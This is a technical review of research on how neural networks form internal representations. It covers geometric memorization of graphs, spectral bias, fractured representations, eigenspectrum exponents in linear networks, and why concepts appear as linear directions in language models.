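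In digit-recognition networks, adding neurons or rescaling their weights without changing the network's function likewise made performance worse under weight noise. But this shows only why a task-specific representation would be useful, not that training would produce one, and the mathematical analysis does not assume any particular training procedure. An explanation based on learning also requires training to favor some solutions over others, and Braun and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that gradient descent does this implicitly. They regard any preference for robustness to weight noise as a bias of the learner, not a general principle.

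### Memorizing a graph one edge at a time

The elephants show what weights could do, but the researchers put them there. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which ordinary training selects an organized representation although a disorganized one would fit the data equally well.

The networks memorize a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of the pairs. Each training example pairs a node with one of its neighbors, so no example relates nodes that are further apart. The network can store these facts in two ways. In a lookup table, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate matrix W encodes which nodes are neighbors. The score for v as a neighbor of u is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). In geometric storage, the score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v), so the positions of the vectors must encode which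 nodes are neighbors.

The main experiments use a graph in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The network receives the last node of a path and has to name the first node after the center. If it used a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back one edge at a time within a single prediction, which is hard to learn when training gives feedback only on the final answer.

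Nevertheless, transformers learned the task on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They trained on all the edges and on the correct first node for 75% of the paths. On the remaining paths, their accuracy was far above chance and sometimes reached 100%. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded. One explanation is that the network embeds the two ends of a path closer together than ends of different paths, so it can find the right first node by proximity.

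This clustering also appeared when the researchers trained only on edges, so it does not depend on the path-finding task. In a small graph whose nodes form a single loop, the similarity between embeddings fell gradually with distance around the loop, even though the training examples covered only immediate neighbors.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several obvious explanations for the preference for geometry:

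- The network might lack the capacity for a lookup table. But when the researchers froze the embeddings at arbitrary values and trained only the layer between them, the same small networks memorized the same graphs.
- Gradient descent might find geometric storage sooner. In wide networks, a lookup table took as few as two steps, while the geometry took about a hundred or more.
- The geometry might be a more compact description. For graphs with about as many edges as nodes, they estimate that a lookup table needs at most twice as many bits, and in some cases no more than the geometry.

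The comparison of compactness rests on an informal proof, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry might still be simpler under a subtler measure of complexity. They also caution that their results, which come from artificial graphs and small to mid-sized networks, may not extend to facts stated in ordinary language.

### A bias toward the leading eigenvectors

To find out where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a network with no layers between the embeddings and the output. It uses the same vectors for both, which rules out an ordinary lookup table. Training moved the embeddings toward a few leading eigenvectors of the matrix A − D, where A has a 1 for each pair of neighbors and D has each node's number of neighbors on its diagonal. The first eigenvector is nearly constant and carries no information about position. The next ones change slowly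 from neighbor to neighbor, so they describe the large-scale layout of the graph. For a loop, they are the slowest sine and cosine waves, which place the nodes on a circle, as the co-occurrence eigenmodes do for the months.

The researchers call this preference a spectral bias. It is surprising because the network had 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes, so it did not have to discard anything. It still used only two dimensions for the loop and for a square grid. Earlier theories explained such a preference by a shortage of dimensions, explicit regularization, early stopping or an objective that covers longer distances, but none of these applies here.

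In the proposed mechanism, the embedding matrix V changes at a rate proportional to CV, where C is a coefficient matrix that also changes during training. V gradually loses its components outside the leading eigenvectors, while C shrinks toward zero along those eigenvectors. CV therefore approaches zero, and training converges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues support this account with measurements on small graphs and a partial proof, but leave a full analysis open.

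The training objective appears to matter, and these networks use cross-entropy. A comparable network with enough dimensions, trained to convergence on squared error, would reproduce A exactly, including the fine detail that the leading eigenvectors omit. Its embeddings would then give no extra weight to the large-scale layout.

The analysis does not explain why deeper networks tend to form a geometry rather than a lookup table, since the simplified network cannot form an ordinary lookup table. This tendency also has exceptions. In one experiment, the researchers trained a three-layer network on the loop with a low learning rate. When the embeddings started with small random values (standard deviation 0.02), the network formed a weak geometry. When the starting values were 50 times as large, it formed a pure lookup table with nearly orthogonal embeddings. With these larger starting values,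 a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, moved the network back toward a geometry.

This is direct evidence that the learner selects the representation. The network could fit the same data with or without large-scale geometry, and the initial scale determined whether that geometry appeared.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the graph experiments, the learner added organization that the task did not require. By contrast, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint position paper, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, that gradient descent failed to adopt an available organization.

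One study examines networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the center as input and outputs the pixel's color. Because the inputs cover a flat square, each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture, so a researcher can see what every neuron contributes.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that generated those images, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users didn't need to have a particular picture in mind, and one lineage eventually produced an image of a skull.

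Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull image. After 100,000 steps, the two networks produced images that looked the same.

The internal pictures were very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers contained irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close an eye, while such changes in the trained network distorted the whole image. Images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight moved the stem without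 disturbing the fruit.

Kumar and colleagues call the disorganized kind a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several unrelated mechanisms, and "entangled" means features that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesize that conventional training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations.

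The trained network might have the same organization in a different coordinate system, since inserting an invertible matrix can disguise it. To test this, the researchers examined the principal components of the activations and also moved all the weights in random directions. Neither check revealed the organization in the trained network, whereas random changes to the evolved network still produced meaningful variations. Networks trained with a standard activation function were also disorganized.

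The experiment supports the first premise well, because two networks found by real search procedures produce the same image in different ways. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent itself, because the comparison covers three images and the judgments about organization are largely visual. The searches also differed in more than the algorithm, since the trained network received only the finished skull, while the evolved one descended from images that people had selected over many generations. Symmetry appeared in that lineage long before the skull did, and people tend to like symmetrical images. Part of the evolved network's organization may therefore come from information in the users' choices that gradient descent never received.

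Kumar and colleagues emphasize the order of discovery more than the difference between evolution and gradient descent. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, when given a Picbreeder image to reproduce, found larger and more complicated networks than the original search had.

The evidence for language models is less direct. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such an error suggests separate mechanisms for the same sum, but because it is a difference in outputs, it cannot show whether models with identical outputs are organized differently inside.

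### Selection by the learner and content from the data

Defenders of inheritance can accept that the learner selects the representation and still deny that it supplies the content. The second premise describes what the loss measures, but the data also affect the representation through the steps of training. Consider again the two-layer linear network. For an input x, a target y and an output ŷ, a gradient step with learning rate η on the squared error changes the first weight matrix by

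−η·W₂ᵀ(ŷ − y)xᵀ.

For a single training example, each row of the gradient for the first-layer weights is a multiple of the input vector. If the initial weights are small enough, the rows of the trained first layer are therefore almost entirely combinations of the training inputs. The data thus help determine which of the equivalent representations training reaches.

A bias toward leading eigenvectors works in a similar way. It selects from a data matrix, and the result depends on that matrix. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the simplified network on different small graphs, the embeddings matched each graph's leading eigenvectors, so this geometry counts as inherited from the data.

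The data also account for a zigzag in deeper networks, which sometimes place neighboring nodes far apart. In a loop of 15 nodes, the slowest wave is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue 2cos(2π/15), or about 1.83. The fastest wave nearly alternates in sign from node to node and has eigenvalue −1.96, which is larger in magnitude. Deeper networks can use negative eigenvalues, so this wave can become prominent in the embeddings. If every node also counts as its own neighbor, each eigenvalue rises by 1, and the two become 2.83 and −0.96. When the researchers added these self-connections to the training data, the zigzag largely disappeared.

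The same reply applies to the linear networks, where the training data determine the geometry once the learner keeps a particular norm small. Underdetermination refutes strict inheritance, because the data alone do not determine which norm the learner minimizes or whether it stores a graph as a lookup table. It does not establish strict creation, because the selected geometry in these cases still changes with the data.

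The view that learning creates regularities still has substantial support when it comes to their form. The learner can determine whether a geometry appears at all, as with the loop, and how steeply its spectrum falls, as with the two norms. A learner also does not have to pass on every regularity in its data. In the skull example, the target image was nearly symmetrical, but the hidden layers found by gradient descent were not.

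Inheritance from the data can still explain a representation's content, such as which nodes or months lie near one another. But predicting the geometry from the data also requires knowing the rule by which the learner selects among possible representations. Researchers have derived such a rule for simplified word-embedding models. For deep networks that memorize graphs, they can compare the trained embeddings with the graph's eigenvectors, but they have no general theory that predicts whether training will produce a geometry or a lookup table.

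## The case that learning reshapes what the data supply

In a preprint, Nakamuta and Teramae give an exact formula for the eigenspectrum of the representation in two-layer linear networks. The variance along each direction is the sum of a term inherited from the inputs and a term added by learning.

The method goes back to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). A two-layer linear network can compute only a linear map, but its layers' weights multiply each other, so the equations for gradient descent are nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues solved them exactly for initial weights aligned with the task. As in the simplified word2vec model, the network learns the directions one after another, here starting with those most strongly correlated with the targets. Nakamuta and Teramae apply this approach to power-law data and track the spectrum of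 the hidden layer.

### An inherited term and a learned term

The inputs have variance λ_k = λ₀k^(−α) along their k-th principal direction. The network has to learn a fixed linear map that produces the targets by multiplying direction k by a strength θ_k, whose square μ_k = θ_k² falls as μ₀k^(−β). The network's first-layer weights start with variance σ_w² and its second-layer weights with variance σ_a². Its output is the sum over the hidden neurons, divided by their number and by a constant γ₀, so the weights have to move further to produce a given output when γ₀ is larger.

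Each hidden activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the variance of the representation along direction k is λ_k times the variance of the first-layer weights for that direction. Before training, the weights have the same variance σ_w² in every direction. The variance along direction k is then σ_w²λ_k, and the representation has the same exponent α as the inputs.

In the simplest case, only the first layer learns. Let m_k be the strength that the network currently gives to direction k. Gradient descent on the squared error closes the gap to the target at the rate

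dm_k/dt = cλ_k(θ_k − m_k), where c = σ_a²/γ₀².

Starting from zero, the solution is m_k = θ_k[1 − exp(−cλ_k t)]. To reach this strength, each neuron's first-layer weight for direction k changes in proportion to its fixed second-layer weight. Across neurons, these changes have variance m_k²/c. They are uncorrelated with the random starting weights, so the two variances add up. Multiplying by λ_k gives the eigenvalue

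ρ_k(t) = σ_w²λ_k + (λ_kμ_k/c)[1 − exp(−cλ_k t)]².

Early in training, cλ_k t is small, so the bracket is approximately cλ_k t and the learned term is cλ_k³μ_k t², which falls with exponent 3α + β. One of the three factors of λ_k is the variance of the input. The other two appear because gradient descent learns high-variance directions faster and the learned term depends on the square of the change in the weights. Late in training, the slow directions have also been learned, so the bracket is 1 and the learned term is λ_kμ_k/c, which falls with exponent α + β.

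The learned term falls faster with rank than the inherited term, so the inherited term is always larger far enough down the spectrum. Suppose λ_k and μ_k are both 1/k, c = 1 and σ_w² = 0.01. After training,

ρ_k = 0.01/k + 1/k².

The learned term is 100 times the inherited one in the first direction, equal to it in the hundredth, and a tenth of it in the thousandth. Fitting a line to the first ten eigenvalues would give an exponent close to 2, while fitting one to ranks above 1,000 would give an exponent close to 1. Two researchers who fitted different ranks could therefore disagree about whether the same network had kept the exponent of its inputs.

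### Four exponents when both layers learn

If the second layer learns too, the learned term also depends on how much that layer grows. Gradient descent keeps the difference between the two layers' weight variances constant in each direction, which makes the equations solvable. Let S = σ_w² + σ_a², and let u_k = γ₀m_k/S measure the learned strength relative to the initial weights. The result is

ρ_k = σ_w²λ_k + (S/2)λ_k[√(1 + 4u_k²) − 1].

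When u_k is small, the bracket is about 2u_k², so the learned term is proportional to m_k². When u_k is large, the bracket is about 2u_k, so the learned term is proportional to m_k. By the end of training, m_k equals θ_k, which falls with exponent β/2 because θ_k² falls with exponent β. The late exponent is therefore α + β for directions in which nearly all the learning happens in the first layer, and α + β/2 for directions in which both layers grow. When both layers grow, the strength θ_k is a product of two growing factors, so each needs to be only about √θ_k.

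| State of the direction | Exponent | With α = β = 1 | Variance of the tenth direction relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inherited term is larger | α | 1 | 1/10 |
| The learned term is larger, but learning has only begun | 3α + β | 4 | 1/10,000 |
| Learning is complete, mainly in the first layer | α + β | 2 | 1/100 |
| Learning is complete, with growth in both layers | α + β/2 | 1.5 | about 1/32 |

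The last column assumes that a single exponent holds from the first direction to the tenth. In general, several exponents hold at once in different parts of the spectrum, because the network learns the leading directions first and the inherited term stays larger far down the spectrum. All four appear only if the second layer starts with much larger weights than the first and γ₀ is large.

These exponents are limits that a particular network may not reach. In their simulation of the linear network, Nakamuta and Teramae set α = β = 1, σ_w = 0.1 and σ_a = 1, with 512 input directions. With these settings, the exact formula gives growth in both layers up to about the fourth direction and growth mainly in the first layer from there to about the four-hundredth, after which the inherited term dominates. The final exponent is about 1.6 at the first direction, rises to 1.8 near the thirtieth and falls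 to 1.5 at the four-hundredth, never reaching 2. Early in training, the slope at the first direction peaks at about 3.7. But at that point the network has hardly begun to learn the tenth direction, which still has about 0.4% of the first direction's variance, while an exponent of 4 would imply 0.01%.

### Why lazy training keeps the inherited exponent

In the lazy regime, the network learns the same map, but the learned term stays too small to affect the spectrum. With a fixed second layer, the final ratio of the learned term to the inherited one is

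γ₀²μ_k/(σ_a²σ_w²).

If μ₁, σ_a² and σ_w² are all 1 and γ₀ is 0.1, the ratio is 0.01 in the first direction and smaller in all the others. Training then adds at most 1% to any eigenvalue, so the exponent stays near α. The outputs are still correct after training, because dividing by a small γ₀ works like the large output multiplier in the example from Simon and colleagues.

The relative size of the two layers matters as well. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, derived exact solutions for inputs with equal variance in every direction. Let d be the amount by which the squared weights of the second layer exceed those of the first, which again stays constant during training. A direction with target strength s ends with hidden variance

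√(s² + d²/4) − d/2.

If two directions have strengths 4 and 1, their hidden variances are also 4 and 1 when d = 0. When d = 100, the variances are about 0.16 and 0.01, a ratio of 16 to 1. When d = −100, they are about 100.16 and 100.01, so the representation varies almost equally in both directions. A layer takes on the structure of the task if its weights start small, but hardly does if they start large.

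The two papers define "lazy" differently. Dominé and colleagues class the network as lazy at d = 100 because the way its outputs respond to small weight changes hardly changes during training. Yet its hidden representation, though small, has a pronounced task structure. Nakamuta and Teramae class a network as lazy when the learned term never exceeds the inherited one, and it is this condition that preserves α.

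### Tests on nonlinear networks

Nakamuta and Teramae also trained networks with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The networks had 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 8,192 hidden neurons, and were trained on 4,096 examples with α = β = 1. In the feature-learning regime, the exponent moved from 1 to 2 over a finite range of directions, beginning with the leading ones, while in the lazy regime it stayed close to 1. The lazy network started with first-layer weights ten times as large and had about half the γ₀, but both networks had the same kind of inputs and targets, so the difference in exponents came from the learner.

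This supports the mechanism, but the test conditions were close to the theory's assumptions. The target map was still linear, and the researchers measured the spectrum before applying the ReLU, when each hidden value is a weighted sum of the inputs. The contrast between the regimes was also moderate. For a linear network with the lazy settings, the exact formula gives a final exponent of 1.25 at the first direction and 1.05 at the tenth.

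Experiments on photographs give different results. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* tracks the spectrum of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, through the layers of several networks. The input spectrum has a rank exponent of 1.35. In untrained copies of ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, the layers had exponents between 1.13 and 1.34. After training, the exponent fell as low as 0.33 in an intermediate layer and was 1.40 in the last. In a simpler convolutional network, the corresponding exponents were 0.56 and 1.46.

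These spectra changed with training while the images stayed the same, and they did not keep the input's exponent. The two-layer linear model does not explain this reshaping. All four of its exponents are at least α, so it cannot produce the flattening in the intermediate layers. The fits also cover only ranks 11 to 200, because the first ten directions mostly reflect differences between the class averages. A linear model with ten outputs could reshape at most ten directions and would leave the rest near α. Depth, nonlinearity or both must therefore contribute to the reshaping.

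### The assumptions behind the formula

The strongest assumption is that the inputs and the target map share the same principal directions. The network then learns each direction independently, so each direction's eigenvalue splits into one inherited term and one learned term. In real tasks, the target may depend on combinations of directions, and learning would mix those directions.

Saxe and colleagues proposed a way to check this condition on any dataset and found that it held approximately for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. But MNIST has only ten classes, so its targets define at most ten directions, and the result is little evidence that the condition holds over the hundreds of directions needed for a power law. For this reason, Nakamuta and Teramae set the number of outputs equal to the number of inputs. They argue that having at least as many outputs as inputs is natural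 for language models and for autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their inputs.

The model also assumes that the target relies most on the directions in which the inputs vary most. But a photograph's label might depend on a faint mark, while most of the variation between photographs comes from lighting. The target strength could then rise with rank, making β negative. With a fixed second layer, α = 1, and β = −0.5, the learned term would end with an exponent of 0.5, so learning would flatten the spectrum.

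Infinite width and unlimited data seem less critical, at least in the linear case, because the simulated network with 8,192 hidden neurons and 4,096 examples closely followed the exact solution. The theory also assumes infinitely small training steps. In *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, Worschech and Rosenow (2024) trained only the first layer of a related network, using one new example at a time. At small learning rates, the error along each direction again shrank at a rate proportional to the input variance along that direction. At larger learning rates, the error was consistently higher than the small-step formula predicts.

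Worschech and Rosenow use random target weights that are on average equally strong in every direction, so the target has no power law of its own. (They use β for something else, and write the exponent of the input spectrum as 1 + β.) The error still falls as a power law of training time over a long period, because the input variances follow a power law. Learning speed can therefore depend on input variance without the target having a matching spectrum. But they track the error and not the spectrum of the representation, so their results do not test the four exponents.

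No one has tested these exponents on a large language model either. Nakamuta and Teramae cite power-law spectra measured in brains and language models as motivation, but leave real data and large models to future work. The formula also assumes squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy. The choice of loss changed the geometry in Li and colleagues' simplified model, so the exponents may not carry over to language models.

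### Whether the target's exponent belongs to the data

Setting one exponent to zero helps separate the inputs' contribution from the target's. If β = 0, the target gives every direction equal strength, as it does for an autoencoder. Both late exponents are then α, so the trained network ends with the spectrum of its inputs. Its exponent can still pass through 3α during training. The target's spectrum doesn't cause this temporary steepening, which occurs because gradient descent learns high-variance directions first.

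If α = 0, the inputs have equal variance in every direction, and any power law in the trained representation comes from the target. Late in training, its exponent is β or β/2. This is one way a representation could have a power-law spectrum when its inputs do not, as in the recordings from mice shown whitened images. But those recordings do not show what target, if any, shaped the animals' visual cortex.

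β can reasonably be counted as a property of the data. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analyze, learning depends on the training set only through the correlations among the inputs and those between inputs and targets. Anyone with the training examples could calculate both, and from them α and β, without training a network. In tree-structured data, for example, the target strengths follow directly from how the data are organized.

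The data determine β only once someone has chosen the target. The same photographs could be labeled by the animal's species or by the place where it was photographed, which would give two values of β with the same α.

An experiment could keep the inputs fixed and change only the targets. Suppose α is 1 and the new targets raise β from 1 to 2. If the representation's spectrum comes only from the inputs, it should not change. In the model of Nakamuta and Teramae, the late exponent should rise from 2 to 3 where most of the learning happens in the first layer, rise from 1.5 to 2 where both layers grow, and stay near 1 in a lazy network.

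## Why concepts are encoded as directions

The exponents in Nakamuta and Teramae's model describe how much a representation varies along each direction, but not whether any direction corresponds to a concept. Many concepts have linear representations in language models, and there are two main explanations for this. One is that next-token prediction and gradient descent produce them, and the other is that they come from statistics of the text.

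A concept can have a direction in the weaker sense that a linear probe can detect it, or in the stronger sense that changing the concept shifts the representation in the same direction whatever the input's other features. The preprint *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits, which are odd or even and also small or large. If a network places these four groups at the corners of a square, the step from even to odd is the same for small digits as for large ones. If it places them at the corners of a tetrahedron, the two steps are at right angles, but a flat surface can still separate odd from even, so a linear probe can succeed there too.

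### From log-odds to parallel directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that the training objective and gradient descent promote parallel directions. Like Korchinski and colleagues, they describe words by yes-or-no attributes, which they call concepts. Each combination of concepts has its own token. "King" and "queen", for example, differ only in gender. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some concepts (here, royalty) and leaves others open (gender).

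The network has a vector f(x) for each context x and a vector g(y) for each token y. The softmax function turns their inner products into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_z exp(f(x)·g(z)).

When one probability is divided by another, the sum over all tokens cancels, which leaves

ln[p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)).

The log-odds are therefore a linear function of the context vector, whatever architecture computes that vector. Training with cross-entropy moves these log-odds toward the true log-odds in the text.

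Suppose that gender is independent of the other concepts, and that the female token is twice as likely as the male one whenever the context leaves gender open. In a well-trained model, g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) both have an inner product of ln 2 with every such context vector, so the two differences have the same component in the space that these context vectors span.

This argument does not constrain the parts of the two differences that lie outside that space, so those parts may not match. If both genders are equally likely, the log-odds are 0 and the shared component is too, so the theorem holds but identifies no direction. If gender depends directly on k other concepts, the theorem guarantees only that the components lie in a common space of at most 2^k dimensions, or eight when k is 3.

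### How gradient descent aligns the directions

For the rest, Jiang and colleagues consider contexts that fix the concept in question. If a context establishes that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have zero probability. Finite vectors can't produce a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart.

Let Δ be the vector of a female token minus that of its male counterpart. Let f₁ be the vector of a context that specifies only "female", and f₀ the vector of one that specifies only "male". Jiang and colleagues isolate the loss

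exp(−f₁·Δ) + exp(f₀·Δ).

Reducing the loss means finding a Δ whose inner product is positive with f₁ and negative with f₀. This is a classification problem like the one with two groups of points, and gradient descent again converges to the widest-margin direction, wherever Δ starts. The problem is the same for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender, so the Δs for all these pairs become parallel. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with suitable lengths, f₁ − f₀ converges to the same direction.

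The alignment can take a long time. Suppose f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (−1, 0) stay fixed, while two differences start at (0, 3) and (0, −3). Gradient descent changes only their first coordinate, which equals ln(1 + 2t) after training time t. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For these two differences, it reaches 0 at t ≈ 10 and 0.8 only at t ≈ 4,000. If they start at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) instead, their cosine similarity is already above 0.98 at t = 1.

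Jiang and colleagues say in the abstract of their paper's published version that they prove linearity results from the loss function and the implicit bias of gradient descent. But their theorems about gradient descent cover only a simplified part of next-token prediction, so the evidence that full training has the same effect comes from experiments.

### Premises about the data

In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues drew concepts from random dependence structures with random probabilities and trained a model to predict all the concepts from a subset. Each context and each token had its own freely adjustable vector, so the input format contained no information about which combinations shared a concept. With three to seven concepts, token differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, the averages ranged from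 0.91 to 1.00.

These results suggest that the conclusion does not require independent concepts. It also holds when some contexts are missing from training. The evidence is weaker when some combinations of concepts never occur. With twelve concepts, the average similarity was still 0.90 for token differences but fell to 0.55 for context differences. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may not have trained long enough, or that the missing combinations added zero probabilities that disturbed the alignment.

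Two other premises are harder to give up. The gradient-descent argument requires contexts that rule out one value of a concept. If "king" still has a small probability, the ideal log-odds are large but finite, and the vectors no longer have to grow without limit toward the widest-margin direction. The definition of a concept direction also assumes that the concept has two values. The months are twelve values arranged in a circle, so no single direction leads from each month to the next.

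Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on a real language model, LLaMA-2. They averaged the differences between the representations of matching passages in two languages, such as French and Spanish. These context differences were more similar to the token differences for related concepts than to those for unrelated ones, which agrees with the predicted alignment between contexts and tokens. The similarities were lower than in the simulations, which the researchers attribute partly to the complexity of natural language. The experiment changed neither the training data nor the objective, so it cannot show which of them produced the alignment.

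### Corpus frequency and linear factual relations

If the objective favors linear representations, it is unclear why only some relations have them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared factual relations within each of three models: two OLMo models, with about one and seven billion parameters, and GPT-J, an older open model with six billion. The training text of all three is public, so the researchers could count how often the subject and object of a fact appeared together.

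Their measure of linearity applies to a whole relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Let s be the representation of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final representation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps separate the two, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates them all:

o ≈ Ws + b.

Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation, using the rate at which o changes with s. To test the formula, they edited one subject's representation to make the model give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score. A relation that fits the formula need not have the parallel token differences of Jiang and colleagues, because W can move different subjects in different directions.

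Across relations and eight stages of OLMo's training, causality correlated with how often, on average, a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together (0.82). It correlated less with the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 when subjects and objects had appeared together more than about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo model. Relations that had passed the threshold early in training were very likely to be linear already at that stage.

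A model can also answer correctly without a linear relation. Given five examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. At one stage of training, the reverse was true of the relation between foods and their countries, which had a causality score of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%.

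Merullo and colleagues then tried to infer the frequencies from the representations. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on measures of linearity along with the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer. For relations left out of the fitting, the random forest predicted the object's frequency to within a factor of ten in about 70% of cases. Without the linearity measures, the success rate was about 30 percentage points lower.

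The method also transferred between models, though unevenly. A forest fitted to OLMo's linearity measures predicted object frequencies in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when the researchers used only accuracy and answer probabilities. In the opposite direction, the figures were 49% and 41%. Predictions of how often a subject and an object appeared together were often little better than guessing the average. Average co-occurrence is closely related to linearity across whole relations, but the linearity measures are much less informative about individual pairs. One forest predicted 5,826 occurrences of Princess Diana from Prince William but only 131 from Prince Harry, when the true count was about 27,000.

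All of a model's relations share the same architecture, objective and optimizer, so these cannot by themselves explain why cities and countries have a linear relation but stars and constellations do not. The difference must involve the content of the relations or how they appear in the text. The learner may still affect how much exposure is necessary for a linear relation to form, since the smaller OLMo model had a threshold about four times that of the larger one. Merullo and colleagues had only three models, so they treat this effect of size as a possibility.

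The correlation does not show that additional co-occurrences would make a relation linear. Facts about countries and facts about stars differ in ways other than frequency, such as how many answers are possible and how varied the surrounding sentences are. The researchers also note that linear representations of common concepts might be easier to find with current methods. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change the number of co-occurrences while keeping the relation and the learner the same.

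### A guarantee at the minimum of the loss

Exact solutions let researchers change the data and the learner separately, but only in much simpler networks. Wang and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer that learns several yes-or-no labels at once, where all combinations of labels are equally common. Training minimizes the squared error plus a small penalty on the squared weights in both layers.

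They first consider inputs that are all at right angles to one another, so no input resembles another with the same label more than one with a different label. They prove that with a ReLU and at least two hidden neurons per label, every global minimum of the loss has parallel directions for each label. If y and y′ are the label vectors of two inputs, with entries of +1 or −1, and n is the number of labels, the inner product of their hidden representations is

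b(n + y·y′),

where b is a positive constant that depends on the inputs and the penalties. For the digits, n = 2, so the inner product is 4b for inputs in the same group, 2b for groups that differ in one label and 0 for groups that differ in both. The squared distance between two groups is therefore 4b or 8b, as it is between neighboring and opposite corners of a square. The inputs form a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the hidden layer turns it into a square.

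This geometry comes from the labels, but it also depends on the learner's bias toward small weights. The same is true of Braun and colleagues' solution for linear networks. The choice of nonlinearity matters less, since in sufficiently wide networks the result also holds for a large family of other nonlinearities, including tanh, which is smooth and S-shaped. But the roles of individual neurons differ. Each active ReLU neuron responds to only one label, whereas a tanh neuron can respond to several.

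Parallel directions also form when the inputs vary more along the directions that distinguish the labels than along other directions. When irrelevant variation is stronger, the guarantee no longer applies, because a nonlinear network can use that variation too. In the theorem, the labels are the concepts themselves, but a language model receives no label for gender or royalty and has to learn such concepts by predicting the next token. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss but doesn't show how training reaches it.

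### The path of training

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, a preprint, solve for the entire course of training in a two-layer linear network. The data have two concepts, shape and color. If s is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, the average representation of a group is

m + sS + cC + scI,

where m, S, C and I are vectors at right angles to one another. S is the effect of shape, C the effect of color and I their interaction. The step from circle to square is 2(S + I) for red objects and 2(S − I) for blue ones. Let ν be the squared length of I divided by that of S. The cosine similarity of the two steps is then

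α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

The value of α is 1 when there is no interaction and 0 when the interaction is as strong as the effect of shape. It also predicts how well a probe generalizes. Suppose a probe trained on red objects to recognize squares misclassifies 2.3% of blue objects when α = 1. Under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues, if the spread of the blue objects and the size of their shape step stay the same, the error rises to about 16% at α = 0.5 and to 50%, or chance, at α = 0.

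The inputs and targets have their own interaction ratios, ν_x and ν_y. Yang and colleagues assume that the second layer always adapts perfectly to the first. If r is the suitably scaled variance of the hidden representation along S or I, and x and y are the corresponding variances of the inputs and targets, gradient descent gives

dr/dt = kxyr / (1 + r)²,

where k is a constant. While r is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. Once r is large, the equation is close to dr/dt = kxy/r, so r grows in proportion to √(xyt). The hidden interaction ratio therefore ends at √(ν_xν_y), and the final similarity is

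α = (1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)).

If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the directions become exactly parallel. Otherwise, with this architecture and objective, the data alone determine how parallel they end up.

The learner still affects the similarity before then. Suppose ν_xν_y is 0.25, so the final similarity is 0.33, and the hidden variances along S and I start out equal. If both scaled variances start at 0.0001, the exact solution gives a peak similarity of about 0.996. If they start at 0.1, the peak is only about 0.65. Exponential growth favors the shape direction at first, and a smaller start gives its variance more time to grow relative to the interaction variance before that trend reverses. The directions stay nearly parallel for a time that grows with the logarithm of the inverse initial scale. If training stops during this period, they look permanently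 parallel, even though further training would make them less so.

This differs from the theory of Jiang and colleagues, in which longer training only improves alignment. The two analyses use different losses and different targets, so both can be correct in their own settings. Together they suggest that imperfect alignment in a language model could mean either that training has not converged or that the data contain interactions which remain at convergence. Yang and colleagues note that interactions in the targets may be considerable in next-token prediction, because each target is a single token sampled from a distribution.

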